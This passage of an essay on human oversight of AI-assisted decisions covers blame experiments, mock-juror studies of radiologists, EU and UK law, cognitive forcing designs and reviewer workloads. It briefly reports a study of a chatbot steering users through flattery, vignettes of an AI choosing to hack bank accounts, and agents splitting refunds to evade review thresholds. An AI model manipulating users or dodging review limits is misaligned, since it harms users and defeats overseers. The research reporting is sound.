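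Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the difference to perceived autonomy. They argue that people see an AI system as acting within limits set by others, and so assume that the human had the real choice. In the second experiment, participants also rated how independently each team member could act. These ratings statistically accounted for 5.3 points of the overall 12.2-point difference in responsibility, which is less than half. Participants gave the ratings after assigning responsibility, so some may have rated the employee as more independent because they had already blamed her.

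The researchers tested two other explanations and rejected both:

- **Threat to self-worth.** People who fear that AI makes them less valuable at work might take responsibility for mistakes to show that they matter. But people with an AI partner did not feel significantly more threatened than people with a human one, and those who felt more threatened took less responsibility.
- **Mind perception.** People might hold an AI system less responsible because they think it can't understand right and wrong or how others feel. They did see less of a mind in the AI system (about 3.6 out of seven, compared with 4.6 to 5.0 for a colleague), but these ratings did not predict how they divided the responsibility.

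The scale may have exaggerated the effect because it offered only the employee and the machine to blame. Someone who thought a machine cannot be responsible for anything, or who wanted to blame the bank, could only move the slider towards the employee or leave it near the middle. Nyilasy and colleagues also did not register their plans in advance, although four experiments are unlikely to have produced similar results by chance.

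Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, avoided the first problem by having people rate each party separately. In their stories, somebody loses money because a human and an AI system together hacked bank accounts. The table shows how much people blamed each of them, out of 100:

| What happened | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI system |
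| --- | --- | --- |
| Human orders the hacking, AI does it | 87 | 47 |
| AI orders the hacking, human does it | 87 | 57 |
| Human asks for money, AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 |
| AI asks for money, human decides to hack | 94 | 26 |

People blamed the AI system more than the human only when the human had asked for something innocent and the system had chosen to commit the crime. When the order included the hacking, they blamed the human more, whether she gave the order or carried it out. The second row is closest to the loan officer's situation, since she acts on what a system proposes, but the comparison is loose because the hacker knows she is committing a crime.

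Carro and Lagnado also told some participants that the company that developed the AI system had either ignored the results of its security tests or not done any. These participants judged the human user less harshly, especially when the user's request had been innocent, but rated the AI system about the same. So people may blame an employee partly because they have not heard about anyone else who might share responsibility. Nyilasy's participants might have judged the loan team's human member less harshly if the story had included the manager who bought the software.

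Other research is mixed. Carro and Lagnado cite studies in which people blamed self-driving cars more than the humans involved. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), a study of bail decisions, people assigned several kinds of responsibility more to humans than to AI systems, whether they advised a judge or decided bail themselves.

### Jurors and radiologists

A mistake can also lead to a lawsuit. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment, published in *NEJM AI*, in which Michael Bernstein and his colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors. The jurors read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed in one case and an abnormality in a patient's chest in the other. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem,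 and whether the jurors learned how often the AI made mistakes.

AZmed, a company that sells AI software for radiology, reports these percentages of jurors who held the radiologist liable:

| Case | AI also missed the problem | AI found the problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brain bleed | 50.0% | 72.9% |
| Lung cancer | 63.5% | 78.7% |

Bernstein warned that missing something the AI had found could be worse for radiologists than missing it without any AI. This is partly reasonable, because a radiologist who dismisses an AI's warning had more to go on than one who never received it. But the jurors knew that the AI had been right, and the radiologist could not have known that. The AI's warning is also little evidence of how carefully she looked, since even a useless system that flagged every scan would have flagged this one.

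When jurors learned that half of the AI's warnings were false alarms, the share who held the radiologist liable in the brain bleed case fell from 72.9 to 48.8 per cent. They may have become too lenient. Far fewer than half of all brain scans show a bleed, so a warning that is right half the time is still a good reason to look again.

Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a later experiment by the same researchers, in which nearly 300 mock jurors considered another missed brain bleed. Jurors were less likely to hold the radiologist liable if she had interpreted the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result than if she had looked at it only after the AI had flagged it. AJMC (2026) notes that it is unknown whether reading the scan twice would protect her when the AI misses the problem. Reading twice also takes longer, so the hospital loses some of the time the AI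 was supposed to save.

These people read short summaries at home or at work. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and must persuade one another, so the percentages do not predict actual verdicts well. The difference between the conditions is more informative because everyone judged the same mistakes.

### Playing safe

A radiologist who knows how jurors react has a reason to avoid disagreeing with the AI. Suppose it flags a possible bleed on a scan that she is almost certain is normal. If she overrules it and is wrong, a jury will hear that she ignored a warning. She can protect herself by reporting the possible bleed or ordering another scan, and either takes little effort. If only one in 500 such scans shows a bleed, 499 patients will have an unnecessary test for every bleed she catches. That might be worthwhile for some conditions and not for others, but she would be deciding based on her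 own risk instead of the patients'.

When the AI finds nothing, the same fear could make her less thorough. If she agrees with it and both are wrong, jurors are relatively forgiving, so she has less to fear from a quick look.

Only some of the loan officer's mistakes come to light. Suppose she reads the plumber's file and thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that he will repay. If she follows the system's recommendation and refuses him, nobody will learn whether he would have repaid. If she approves the loan, there is a 10 per cent chance that he defaults, and the bank will have a record that she overruled the system. She may well refuse him even though she believes the system is wrong.

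If the officer's only concern is the time it takes to check, giving her a larger share of the losses would make her check more. But blame that depends on whether she disagreed with the system would give her a reason to follow the recommendation and no reason to read the file. To encourage reading, a bank would have to judge her on how she reached each decision, including those in which she agreed with the system.

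The experiments tested jurors, not radiologists, so it is unclear how often professionals behave this way. Doctors and loan officers also have other motives, such as concern for the patient or applicant.

### The EU's rules on oversight

The experiments mostly asked people to divide blame between a human and a machine, but European law puts most of the duties on organizations. Under the EU's AI Act, these are the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it. The Act classes software that assesses people's creditworthiness or filters job applications as high-risk. If the loan officer's bank operated in the EU, it would be the deployer, and a regulator could fine the bank, but not the officer, for poor oversight.

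Two articles deal with the person who signs off:

- **Article 14** requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limitations, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.
- **Article 26** requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

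These rules largely match the philosophical conditions of knowledge and control. An officer who needs her supervisor's permission for every override arguably lacks the authority that Article 26 requires. But the rules do less to ensure that reviewers pay attention. Being aware of automation bias does not necessarily prevent it, and faulty advice misled the doctors in Pakistan despite their training. Neither article sets a minimum time for reviewing each case, although a court could decide that "support" includes enough time.

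These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for systems used in areas such as lending and hiring, but a law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, the new date is 2 August 2028. So no court has ruled on how much authority or competence is enough.

### When a score is already the decision

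Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the example of an online credit application that is refused automatically. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still give their view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

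The word "solely" seems to let companies avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software proposes. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after a poor score from SCHUFA, which then declined to explain in detail how it had calculated it. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

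The Court ruled that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Otherwise, the applicant could not have got an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA could have said it had decided nothing and the lender could not have explained a score it had not calculated.

This ruling suggests that if an outside company supplies the loan officer's recommendations and she accepts nearly all of them, the company may have made the decision on the plumber before she opened her queue. Her signature would then not be enough to avoid Article 22. The Court did not say exactly how strongly a lender must rely on a score. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases, so it is less clear whether the ruling covers lenders who depart from the score more often.

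If the officer makes up her own mind, the plumber loses his right under Article 22 to demand that a human intervene, because one already has. This is reasonable if she read his file. If she only appeared to read it, he is worse off than if the bank had admitted that the decision was automatic.

### The British test

Under the United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act allows more automated decisions than EU law does, but for significant ones a company must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene.

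Earlier guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, says that for human involvement to be meaningful, reviewers must play an active part instead of routinely applying the recommendation. They need the authority and competence to go against it, and they should weigh it alongside the other available information.

Cigna's process averaged 1.2 seconds per claim, so it would very likely have failed such a test. The loan officer's case is harder to judge, because she has time to read each file but may not use it. If she read the previous applicant's file but skipped the plumber's, she may have been meaningfully involved in only the first decision, although she signed both. The plumber would find this very hard to prove without the bank's records.

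### Does human oversight make bad systems acceptable?

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and argues that they can do harm. People are mostly unable to provide the oversight that the policies require, and the false assurance of oversight legitimizes algorithms that governments should not be using. Officials can answer criticism of an algorithm by saying that a human makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, they can blame that human, while the agency and the software company escape responsibility.

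The American case *State v. Loomis* (2016) illustrates the worry about legitimacy. A defendant objected that the judge who sentenced him had considered his score from COMPAS, the program that predicts reoffending. The company that made COMPAS kept its method secret, so he could not check how it had calculated the score. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to keep using such scores, with warnings about their limitations, partly because a score could not determine the sentence and judges were free to disagree with it. If judges in practice rely heavily on the score, their freedom to disagree does more to justify the program's use than to protect defendants.

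The experiments in which reviewers check an AI system's output only partly support Green's first point, because Vaccaro and colleagues found that reviewers can improve on the system when they are better at the task than it is. His second point is harder to test, because nobody knows how many agencies would have abandoned an algorithm if they could not have promised human oversight.

There are also good reasons to keep the rules. Without them, a bank could remove the officer and leave the plumber with nobody to hear his explanation. The rules also give courts and regulators something to enforce, as the SCHUFA ruling shows. The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, use suitable data and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, so it does not rely on reviewers alone.

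Green still opposes letting governments run algorithms unsupervised. He proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its plan for human oversight works. He also wants the public to be able to review the justification and the evidence before the agency adopts the algorithm. This seems the best answer to his own objection, because it requires the agency to prove that human oversight works.

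Suppose a regulator would accept lending software only if no more than 2 per cent of self-employed applicants received a wrong decision. If the software is wrong about 5 per cent of them, officers have to catch 60 per cent of its errors without adding any of their own. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who consulted the chatbot rejected only 20 per cent of its wrong answers. If officers caught the same share, 4 per cent of these applicants would still receive a wrong decision, so an officer's signature on every letter would not be enough reason to approve the software.

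## Which ways of presenting a decision make people think for themselves?

If officers catch too few of the lending software's errors, the bank could try changing what they see on the screen. It could make them think before they see the recommendation, explain the recommendation, or show how uncertain it is. It could also replace the single answer with a short list, or with arguments for and against the loan. Most of these changes give officers something extra to do or read for each of the 60 files they handle a day, so a design that makes them more independent on the first file could leave them too tired or hurried to read the last one.

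### Thinking before seeing the answer

Cognitive forcing is a design that makes people think before they see or accept a recommendation. Hospitals used the idea before AI, for example by having doctors pause before settling on a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions for AI advice. In one, people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's and could then change it. In another, they waited 30 seconds while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image. In the third, they saw the AI's suggestion only if they clicked a button.

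The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. They had to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a substitute with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. For comparison, some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, and some had no AI. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to replace:

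| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing helped people resist the AI's mistakes, though they still did much worse on those questions than people without AI. It made no significant difference to their overall results. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these figures imply that when it was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72 per cent of the time with immediate suggestions and 67 per cent with forcing. Forcing raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong, but seems to have lowered it by about five when the AI was right.

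With those gains and losses, forcing improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 21 per cent of the time. At the 2 per cent error rate assumed for the bank, forcing would make decisions worse. This is a rough estimate, and the five-point loss could be due to chance. The AI was also much better at the task than the participants, so disagreeing with it could greatly reduce their accuracy. A loan officer who knows how plumbers earn their money might lose less accuracy.

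People found the forcing designs more complex than immediate suggestions (2.95 against 2.64 out of five). When the AI was wrong, they tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A company that chooses software by asking its staff what they prefer could therefore pick a design that helps them less when the AI is wrong. But the average difference in liking was small (3.62 against 3.78) and could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that people generally dislike being made to think.

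The benefits also differed between people. Buçinca and colleagues divided participants by how much they enjoyed demanding thinking. Those who enjoyed it more were already better at the task. On questions the AI got wrong, they chose the best ingredient and substitute 11 per cent of the time with forcing and 2 per cent without. For the others, the figures were 6 and 3 per cent, which is not a reliable difference.

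Deciding first also made hurried people less likely to follow flawed advice in the experiment with sick aliens. More recent tests of other kinds of forcing are less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues had 214 people review an AI system's plans and drafts for writing tasks, some with planted errors. After seeing the draft, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, and another had to consider what would happen if a step changed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

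People who identified assumptions accepted faulty work less often than people who considered changes, but neither group differed reliably from people with no forcing questions. The abstract's claim that identifying assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance" is therefore stronger than the results support. One reason for the lack of a clear benefit may be that everyone, including the comparison group, had to answer questions about whether they understood the plan and whether it was ready to use. People thought considering changes was the more helpful exercise, although the group that did it over-relied the most.

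*AI Watchdog* (2026) tested cognitive forcing in conversations with a chatbot that used manipulative techniques such as flattery. The 150 participants followed the chatbot's steering 71.7 per cent of the time without help and 53.7 per cent of the time with a warning at the relevant moment. Those who also had to write a reply to the warning followed the steering 63.0 per cent of the time, which did not differ reliably from either of the other rates. The groups were small, so this doesn't show that writing a reply made the warning less effective, but it gives no reason to require one. The paper also cites research by Vejandla and colleagues in which cognitive forcing failed to protect people from a biased AI system when they made decisions about mental health emergencies.

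Timing may explain these results. Buçinca's designs all withheld the suggestion at first, while Ghosh's questions came after people had read the AI's work. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* argues that early advice leads people to favour one answer from the start, while people who judge first have alternatives to compare it with. This is a prediction, and the experiments differed in too many other ways to confirm it. Still, a bank that wants to try forcing has better reason to delay the recommendation than to add a comment box underneath it.

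### When does an explanation help?

An explanation should let the officer see when the system has reasoned badly. In the meal experiment, people who were immediately shown the AI's suggestion also saw which ingredients it had recognized and how each substitute compared on carbohydrate and flavour. But the AI made mistakes because it failed to recognize the main ingredient. To notice this, people had to find what was missing from the list by checking it against the photograph, which was much of the work of answering the question themselves.

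*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh up the effort of checking advice. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises its conclusion as being that explanations stop people from accepting wrong advice only if they make checking it easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. An explanation is therefore of little use if checking it takes as long as doing the task.

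Vasconcelos and colleagues use this account to interpret earlier research. They suggest that explanations failed in one experiment because judging whether a text was positive or negative was too easy for an explanation to save any work. For a harder task, questions from a law school admission test, they suggest the explanations were too complicated. Explanations did help people find errors in answers to difficult, open-ended questions. The account fits these results, but the researchers already knew them when they applied it.

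An explanation that is quicker to check could make checking worthwhile at lower error rates. Under the costs assumed for the bank, an eight-minute check cost £5 and was worthwhile only if more than 0.83 per cent of recommendations were wrong. Suppose the explanation for "decline" showed the plumber's income this year beside last year's, and the officer could then catch the same share of errors in two minutes. The check would cost £1.25 and be worthwhile at any error rate above about 0.21 per cent. For an officer who bears a tenth of the loss, the threshold would fall from 8.3 to 2.1 per cent. If the explanation were just the words "falling income", she would still have to open the file to check it, and neither threshold would fall.

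An explanation could even do harm if it makes the officer trust the system without helping her check it. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026, in *Decision Support Systems*) tested this in an experiment with 200 people. The participants judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000, and could change their answers after seeing an AI system's. The researchers had altered the data so that the AI was wrong half the time. About half the participants also saw how much each feature of the car had influenced the AI's estimate.

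People who thought the AI was transparent, meaning they could see how it reached its answers, also tended to think it was competent and to hold it responsible for the outcome. People who held either of these views more strongly switched from a right answer to a wrong one more often. Among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible, those who found it more transparent switched this way less often. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations have both helpful and harmful effects, and that the harmful ones can outweigh the helpful ones.

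The randomized part of the experiment gives this conclusion little support. The correlation between getting explanations and switching to a wrong answer was only 0.105, or about 0.3 extra wrong switches per person over 12 cars, which could easily be chance. The links with trust and responsibility were stronger, but people rated both after finishing the task. Someone who had changed several answers because of the AI might reasonably say the AI was responsible for the outcome. This also limits what the experiment can show about whether people check less because they feel less responsible.

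Some designers leave out part of the explanation so that people have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this with 264 people finding the shortest route through a network and 210 people correcting spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, but *AI Watchdog* reports that full explanations reduced it more. If that is right, leaving out part of the explanation gives people more work and protects them less from wrong suggestions.

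### Uncertainty, short lists and arguments

An uncertainty display could reduce the officer's work by showing which files most need reading. Suppose 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and the system marks 100 as uncertain, including 12 of the wrong ones. Reading only those 100 files takes about 13 hours instead of 133. If she catches 60 per cent of the errors in the files she reads, she catches about seven, compared with 12 if she reads everything. But she misses all eight errors in the unmarked files, and the display has given her a reason not to look for them.

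Evidence on whether people use such displays well is mixed. In the meal experiment, some of those who saw suggestions immediately also saw the AI's confidence level whenever it was low. They did no better than people who saw only the explanation, but each person saw just three wrong suggestions with each design, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. In the later diagnostic trial, however, accuracy ratings beside ChatGPT's recommendations helped the doctors.

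Showing people a short list instead of one answer reminds them that there are alternatives. The people who saw several analyses of the same data were less easily misled, but they had more work to do. A list also gives little protection if every item contains the same mistake. The AI in the meal experiment offered four substitutes, but when it missed the main ingredient, all four were substitutes for the wrong one. Similarly, if lending software misread the plumber's income, it might offer the officer "decline", "approve a smaller loan" and "ask for a guarantor", all in response to a problem the plumber didn't have.

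Showing people the arguments for and against might expose the mistake, since the case for the plumber would presumably include the fact that his income recovers every autumn. Deliu (2025), in *Cognitive Dissonance Artificial Intelligence (CD-AI)*, proposes a system that presents the strongest case on each side and withholds a conclusion. Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, propose AI agents that openly disagree, including one that acts as a devil's advocate. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) gives a reason to go beyond cognitive forcing: the designs Buçinca tested delay the machine's decision but still explain only that decision.

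None of the three papers tests whether these proposals help reviewers decide better. The load could be considerable, because the officer has two arguments to read and no default to fall back on. Deliu lists decision paralysis among the risks and suggests adjusting the difficulty to the user. Also, most loan applications are probably not close calls. If the software writes a persuasive case against every good applicant, the officer may start refusing people she would otherwise have approved.

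Xu and colleagues distinguish effort that helps people analyse a problem from effort wasted on things like a cluttered screen. Designers should remove the second kind, but useful effort can be tiring too. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes Louise David and colleagues' analysis of more than 100 studies, which found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks. An officer who has to think hard about 60 files may well look for a way to avoid that effort.

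The experiments on forcing found no increase in difficulty or mental load, but they were short. Buçinca's participants rated the task as equally difficult with forcing and with immediate suggestions (2.84 and 2.86 out of five), and Ghosh and colleagues report that identifying assumptions did not increase mental load. The first experiment took about 15 minutes and the second about an hour, so neither can show how forcing affects someone who has already reviewed dozens of files that day.

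### The plumber's application on two screens

Suppose the plumber applies in August, when his income is lowest. On one screen, the officer sees the software's recommendation first. On the other, she sees it only after recording her own judgement and at least one plausible alternative, as *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* advises.

| Step | Recommendation first | Own judgement first |
| --- | --- | --- |
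| 1 | She sees "decline", with the reason "income falling since April". | She sees the plumber's monthly income for the past two years and no recommendation. |
| 2 | She looks at a chart of the past five months, which shows his income falling. | She notices that his income also fell last summer and recovered in October. |
| 3 | She can confirm the refusal or open the full file. She confirms it. | She enters "approve". As the best reason to refuse, she writes that trade might not recover this year. |
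| 4 | The bank sends the refusal. | She sees "decline" and its reason, checks them against what she has noticed, and keeps her answer. |

On the first screen, the explanation accurately describes the past five months and matches the chart. Nothing she sees there suggests a mistake, so she would need some other reason to open the file. On the second screen, she already has an explanation for the fall in income when she learns that the software's answer differs from hers.

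However, the second screen differs in both its order and its two-year chart, and the chart may matter more. If the bank put that chart on the first screen, the officer could check "income falling" with almost no extra work. This would be worth trying first, because it makes checking easier instead of making accepting harder. But it would help only with mistakes the bank had anticipated. If the software had confused the plumber with someone of the same name, the chart would show two years of the wrong man's income and still look convincing.

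Deciding first could catch a wider range of mistakes, but it takes longer. If an application takes 30 seconds on the first screen when she only confirms the recommendation, and four minutes on the second, 60 applications take half an hour on the first screen and four hours on the second. Four hours still fits into her day, but she now makes 60 judgements of her own and has to reconsider each one that differs from the software's recommendation. The bank could limit the extra work by using the second screen only for self-employed applicants, if that is where the software makes most of its mistakes. If one applicant in ten is self-employed, those applications would take her 24 minutes a day.

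She could still avoid the work by entering "decline" for all of them without looking and then changing her answer whenever the software recommends approval. Her final decisions would look the same as if she had accepted every recommendation, but the bank would have a record that her first answers were all "decline".

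## How can an organisation keep someone answerable?

A record showing that an officer always enters "decline" first has no effect unless somebody asks her to explain it. Psychologists have tested whether having to explain decisions makes people check automated advice more carefully. The results are mixed and seem to depend on what people have to explain and to whom. Experiments have also tested training and a second reviewer. Most other changes to jobs and workloads are proposals with less direct evidence.

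### Does accountability make people check?

In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested accountability using a simulated flight task similar to their earlier one. People made fewer errors of omission and commission when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. A loan officer who has to answer for clearing her queue by five o'clock is also accountable, but the deadline gives her a reason to check less.

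Professionals were harder to influence. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues varied how accountable pilots were in simulated flights and found no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. But careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, so this doesn't show that giving staff a new duty would have the same effect.

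*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a similar correlation. Among 39 students who used an automated aid, those who said it let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. This is some of the more direct evidence that people check less when they feel less responsible. However, the students said this after the task, so some may have been making excuses for their mistakes.

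Another experiment in the report tested training as a remedy on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Students told only that they could check its instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the wrong ones. Those told that they must check followed 3.31, which was not a reliable improvement. A third group also learned about automation bias and how to avoid it, and followed 2.59. This training did not help students notice the events that the aid had missed.

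Neither a second crew member nor the word "Verify" beside each instruction made a significant difference. The experiment compared only 48 pairs with 48 people working alone, so it could have missed a modest benefit. The second person also had to work through 75 multiplication problems, which made the test less favourable to pairs but more realistic, since a second reviewer in an office usually has other work.

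### Explaining reasons or results

In an interview with Beck (2017), the psychologist Philip Tetlock said that accountability almost always influences decisions, but that only "quite specialized, carefully crafted forms" make people more self-critical. In his account, people who know what their audience thinks can save effort by agreeing with it. If they don't know, and haven't yet committed to a view, they have to anticipate objections. A loan officer who knows that her manager is proud of the new software can therefore prepare for the manager's questions by following its recommendations.

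*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed research on when accountability reduces biases, has no effect on them or makes them worse. Hall (2015) cites the review as evidence that accountability can do both good and harm, and mentions other research that linked it to more age stereotyping and flawed performance evaluations.

Researchers have often favoured holding people accountable for how they decide (process accountability) rather than for how things turn out (outcome accountability). One reason is that outcomes depend partly on luck. A loan officer's good decision to lend can still end in a default, and blaming her for it would teach her to refuse similar applicants.

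*The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) challenges this preference. In three experiments, process accountability led to better judgements than outcome accountability in simple tasks, where each piece of information counts separately, but not in complex tasks, where the meaning of one piece depends on another. The plumber's application is complex in this sense, because a falling income is worrying for a salaried applicant but normal for a plumber in summer.

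Recent experiments have looked specifically at accountability for checking AI. In *When humans stop thinking*, Le and Kunz had 1,370 people imagine service jobs reviewing an AI system's work. In the first of six experiments, people checked four social media posts for a clothes shop. One post wrongly said the shop was always open, and another wrongly offered free shipping on all orders. Some people read that they had to check everything thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager. Others read that basic checks were enough and that no manager would review the posts.

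People who felt less accountable reported more complacency, and people who reported more complacency accepted the wrong posts more often. Each extra point of complacency was associated with about 75 per cent higher odds of accepting the post about opening hours. The link between accountability and complacency also appeared in the other five experiments, including one with 160 retail workers.

These results are weaker evidence than an experiment usually provides. The analyses seem to use people's ratings of how accountable they felt, not the instructions they were randomly assigned. A conscientious person might feel accountable, report little complacency and catch the mistakes, whatever instructions she read. Apart from the link through complacency, feeling less accountable also had no significant link with accepting the wrong posts. And since the instructions told one group to do only basic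 checks, that group may have checked less because it was following them.

In a later experiment, people handled a refund request. Feeling less accountable was clearly linked to complacency only among people who imagined having both a complicated procedure and several other urgent tasks. If this is right, accountability matters most for reviewers with the least time to check.

The last experiment compared process and outcome accountability. People reviewed an AI-written letter that wrongly blamed a customer's power supply for a faulty television. When the company judged people on following its procedures, the more complacent ones were more inclined to accept the AI's mistake. When it judged them on results, this link disappeared. Le and Kunz conclude that outcome accountability protects against complacency, although they do not show that it reduced errors overall.

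This is a poor argument against asking people for their reasons, because the process group only had to follow a procedure. An officer can open the file, tick a box and click "decline" without thinking about the applicant. To find out whether she thought about him, the bank could pick two of her 60 decisions at random each day and ask what in the files supported them. It would have to include cases in which she agreed with the software, ask before anyone knew how the loans turned out, and keep the questioner's own opinion from her. At five minutes each, these conversations would take ten minutes a day. She could read a file for the first time after the bank picked it, so the questioner should also check when she opened it.

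### How many reviewers does a company need?

A duty to explain decisions does little if the reviewer has no time to read the cases. Suppose a company's AI agents take 1,000 actions an hour and send 10 per cent of them, or 100, to a person for review. One reviewer would have 36 seconds for each. If each review takes three minutes, the company needs five reviewers working without a pause, or six if each gets a ten-minute break every hour.

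Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, include oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the problems that concern them. For the lone reviewer, this happens after the first 20 cases of every hour, even if she is well rested. A company that will pay for only one reviewer has four honest ways out:

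| Response | What happens each hour | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Review by stakes | She reviews the 20 riskiest actions, and the other 80 go ahead | Nobody catches mistakes among the 80 beforehand |
| Cap the queue | The agents take only 200 actions, of which she reviews 20 | The company loses four-fifths of the output |
| Automate fully | All 1,000 actions go ahead, and the system's owner answers for them | Nobody can stop a single bad action |
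| Do not deploy | People do the work | The company loses any savings |

Choosing which actions to review by their stakes makes sense when a few actions could do most of the harm. Suppose 5 per cent of the 100 actions are wrong, and a mistake costs £2 to put right among the 80 minor actions but £2,000 among the 20 serious ones. Reviewing the 80 would take four hours and cost £150 at the loan officer's wage of £37.50 an hour, to prevent at most £8 of harm. Reviewing the 20 would cost £37.50 and prevent £1,200 of harm if the reviewer catches 60 per cent of the mistakes.

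The company also has to consider whether it can undo a mistake and whether anyone would notice it in time. A bank can reverse a refusal, but the plumber would first have to know that the refusal was wrong. By then he may have lost work because he couldn't buy a van.

People can get round such a rule by splitting a large action into small ones. If refunds over £1,000 need review, an agent or an employee can pay £3,000 as four refunds of £750. A manager with a long queue can also reclassify risky actions as routine. The company could make both harder by counting related payments together and having someone outside the manager's team set the limits.

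Mitchell and colleagues propose other ways to save a reviewer's attention. Software can check whatever needs no judgement, such as whether an account number is valid. An agent can also finish a unit of work and show all its changes together, so the manager sees the deletion of 400 duplicate records as one plan. But reviewing changes together could easily come to resemble Cigna's process if she can approve the whole batch without looking at it.

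A cap works only if the agents wait for the reviewer's decision. If the company lets actions through after an hour without review, the reviewer has as little control as before, and the company can still say that it sends risky actions for review.

Full automation can be better than a 36-second human review, because it makes someone who can change the system responsible for its decisions. The system's owner would have to test it on cases with known answers, watch for mistakes and compensate anyone harmed by them. For decisions such as loans, the law may still entitle people to have a human consider their case.

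The last option, not deploying, is reasonable more often than it may seem. The reviews take 300 minutes for every 1,000 actions, or 18 seconds per action. If the agents save less than 18 seconds of human work per action, reviewing them takes more time than they save. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to decide whether to deploy a system as well as which controls to apply.

### Keeping reviewers alert

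Even with enough reviewers, attention and skill can decline, and people approving an agent's requests can develop approval fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues list measures against this but do not test them, and companies and reviewers can game them all.

Enforced breaks are the simplest measure. A reviewer can get round them by rushing through her last ten cases, and a company can count the minutes when its software is down as rest. Rotation moves people between tasks, or between working with and without AI. It does little good if the next task is another queue of approvals, and someone who moves every week may never learn what a normal case looks like. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest dividing long or high-stakes jobs among several people in shifts. Each handover needs care, because the new reviewer did not see what the agent did earlier.

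Practising without AI helps people keep their skills. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* points to airline pilots, who sometimes fly by hand to stay in practice. Deciding three applications a day without a recommendation would take the loan officer 24 minutes. The bank could also compare her decisions with the software's to get some idea of how often the software is wrong. The exercise wouldn't work if she looked up the recommendations or her manager gave her three easy files.

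Planted errors test attention more directly, though the bank has to make sure no real customer gets the resulting letter. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining.

One planted error a day gives 20 a month. If the officer catches 12 of them, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39 to 78 per cent, so the bank would have little reason to discipline her for doing worse than a colleague who caught 15. If ten officers together caught the same share of 200 planted errors, the range for the group would be about 53 to 67 per cent, which is precise enough to show that the bank shouldn't count on reviewers to catch nearly everything.

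An officer could catch every planted error by overruling every recommendation, so the bank also has to count how often she rejects good ones. Officers may learn to recognize the tests if the false applicants have odd names or the mistakes are always the same, and they may warn one another. A manager who wants good figures can plant obvious mistakes. Planting errors also makes mistakes more common, so officers may check more carefully during a test than usual.

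Companies can also track how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they overrule the system. Both measures are easy to fake. A reviewer can leave a file open while doing something else. If her manager expects her to overrule 2 per cent of recommendations, she can reverse one close case a day without reading any of the others. Mitchell and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target.

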